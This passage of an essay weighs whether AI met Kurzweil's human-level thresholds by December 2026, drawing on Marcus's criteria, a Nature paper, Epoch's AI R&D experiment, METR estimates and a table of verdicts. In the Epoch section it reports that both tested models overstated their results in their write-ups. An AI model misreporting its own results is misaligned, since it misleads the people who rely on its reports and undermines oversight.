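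The list is much easier to apply than "human level", but parts of it are still vague. Marcus does not specify how complicated the film may be or how many mistakes the viewer may make. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* planned to settle a market on the list by "general consensus", admitted that this was not well defined, and declined to bet for that reason. The "bug-free" requirement is clear, but so strict that most professional programmers would fail it. Under the rule about three tasks, a system that understood films, novels and proofs would count as AGI even if it could not cook or write a long program.

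*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures, uses a narrower milestone called the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The definition avoids listing every skill a programmer needs, but no company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to guess what it would do.

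### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

By 2026, some researchers thought the argument about dates was over. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* that February, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already have general intelligence. They observed that we call people intelligent without requiring them to be perfect or to have mastered every field. A brilliant chemist may know no law and speak only one language. They argued that existing systems meet the same standard. Todd makes the narrower claim that AI has arguably gone beyond human-level problem solving in mathematics.

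Chen and colleagues are right that many critics ask more of machines than of people. But the chemist could learn some law in a few years, and next month she will remember what she learned today. People take this ability for granted when they call someone intelligent, so they rarely mention it. The low score for long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test suggests that the models of 2025 could not learn and remember in this way, at least without extra software to store notes for them.

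Much of this argument is about what "generally intelligent" means. Chen and colleagues could accept every result in Hendrycks and colleagues' test and still call a system with a poor memory generally intelligent, since some people with amnesia are. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can replace a chemist would reasonably care more about the system's memory.

Kurzweil was still holding to 2029 months after their article came out, so he presumably thinks that his own threshold is higher than theirs.

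### The systems of December 2026

By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to Todd, which is strong evidence of expert ability in that field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives evidence in the other direction. Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

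The following verdicts apply this evidence to each of the thresholds that Kurzweil has given:

| Kurzweil's threshold | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match the most skilled humans in a given domain | Met in some domains | Machines have beaten the best people at chess since 1997 |
| Do so in most respects | Disputed | Words: Kurzweil has not listed the respects |
| Pass the Turing test | Disputed | Words: machines pass some short versions. Facts: nobody has run the test in the Kapor bet |
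| Perform any cognitive task an educated human can | Disputed | Words: it depends which educated human |
| Do what an expert in every field can do, all at once | Disputed, probably unmet | Facts: reliability over long projects. Words: how good an expert |
| Do anything a human can do | Unmet | People do physical jobs that robots cannot yet do reliably |
| Match or beat any human at every single thing | Unmet | Human researchers found a better training method |
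| Do everything any human can do, to a superior level | Unmet | Physical work again, and the training method if "any human" includes the best researchers |

The unmet thresholds are the easiest to judge, because they say "every" or "anything" and one failure is enough.

The threshold in his email to Marcus is harder to apply. Very few educated people could have invented the training method in Epoch's experiment. If "an educated human" means a typical graduate, the models' failure does not count against them, because the graduate would have failed too. If it means any educated person at all, the models have not met the threshold, because the researchers who found the method are educated people and performed a cognitive task that the models couldn't. People who agree on the 15 percent and the 2 percent can therefore still disagree about whether the models meet the threshold.

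The standard of an expert in every field is ambiguous in the same way. A competent AI researcher might work for years without finding a method that good, so a model that fails to find one may still be as capable as most researchers. The result for the newer models is stronger evidence against them, because a specialist who already knows about a method can usually get it to work.

For this threshold, though, the main disagreement is about facts. Experts carry out projects that last for weeks, and a system that usually succeeds at short tasks may not manage that. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80 percent success. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and the model could not correct its mistakes, the chance of finishing it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Models can often notice and fix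 their mistakes, which raises the figure, and newer systems can handle longer tasks. Researchers could measure their reliability by giving them month-long projects in a random sample of professions and having specialists mark the results blind.

An experiment of that sort could not settle the disputes about words. If a new model matched the human training method, people would learn something important about machines, but they still wouldn't know which educated human Kurzweil had in mind.
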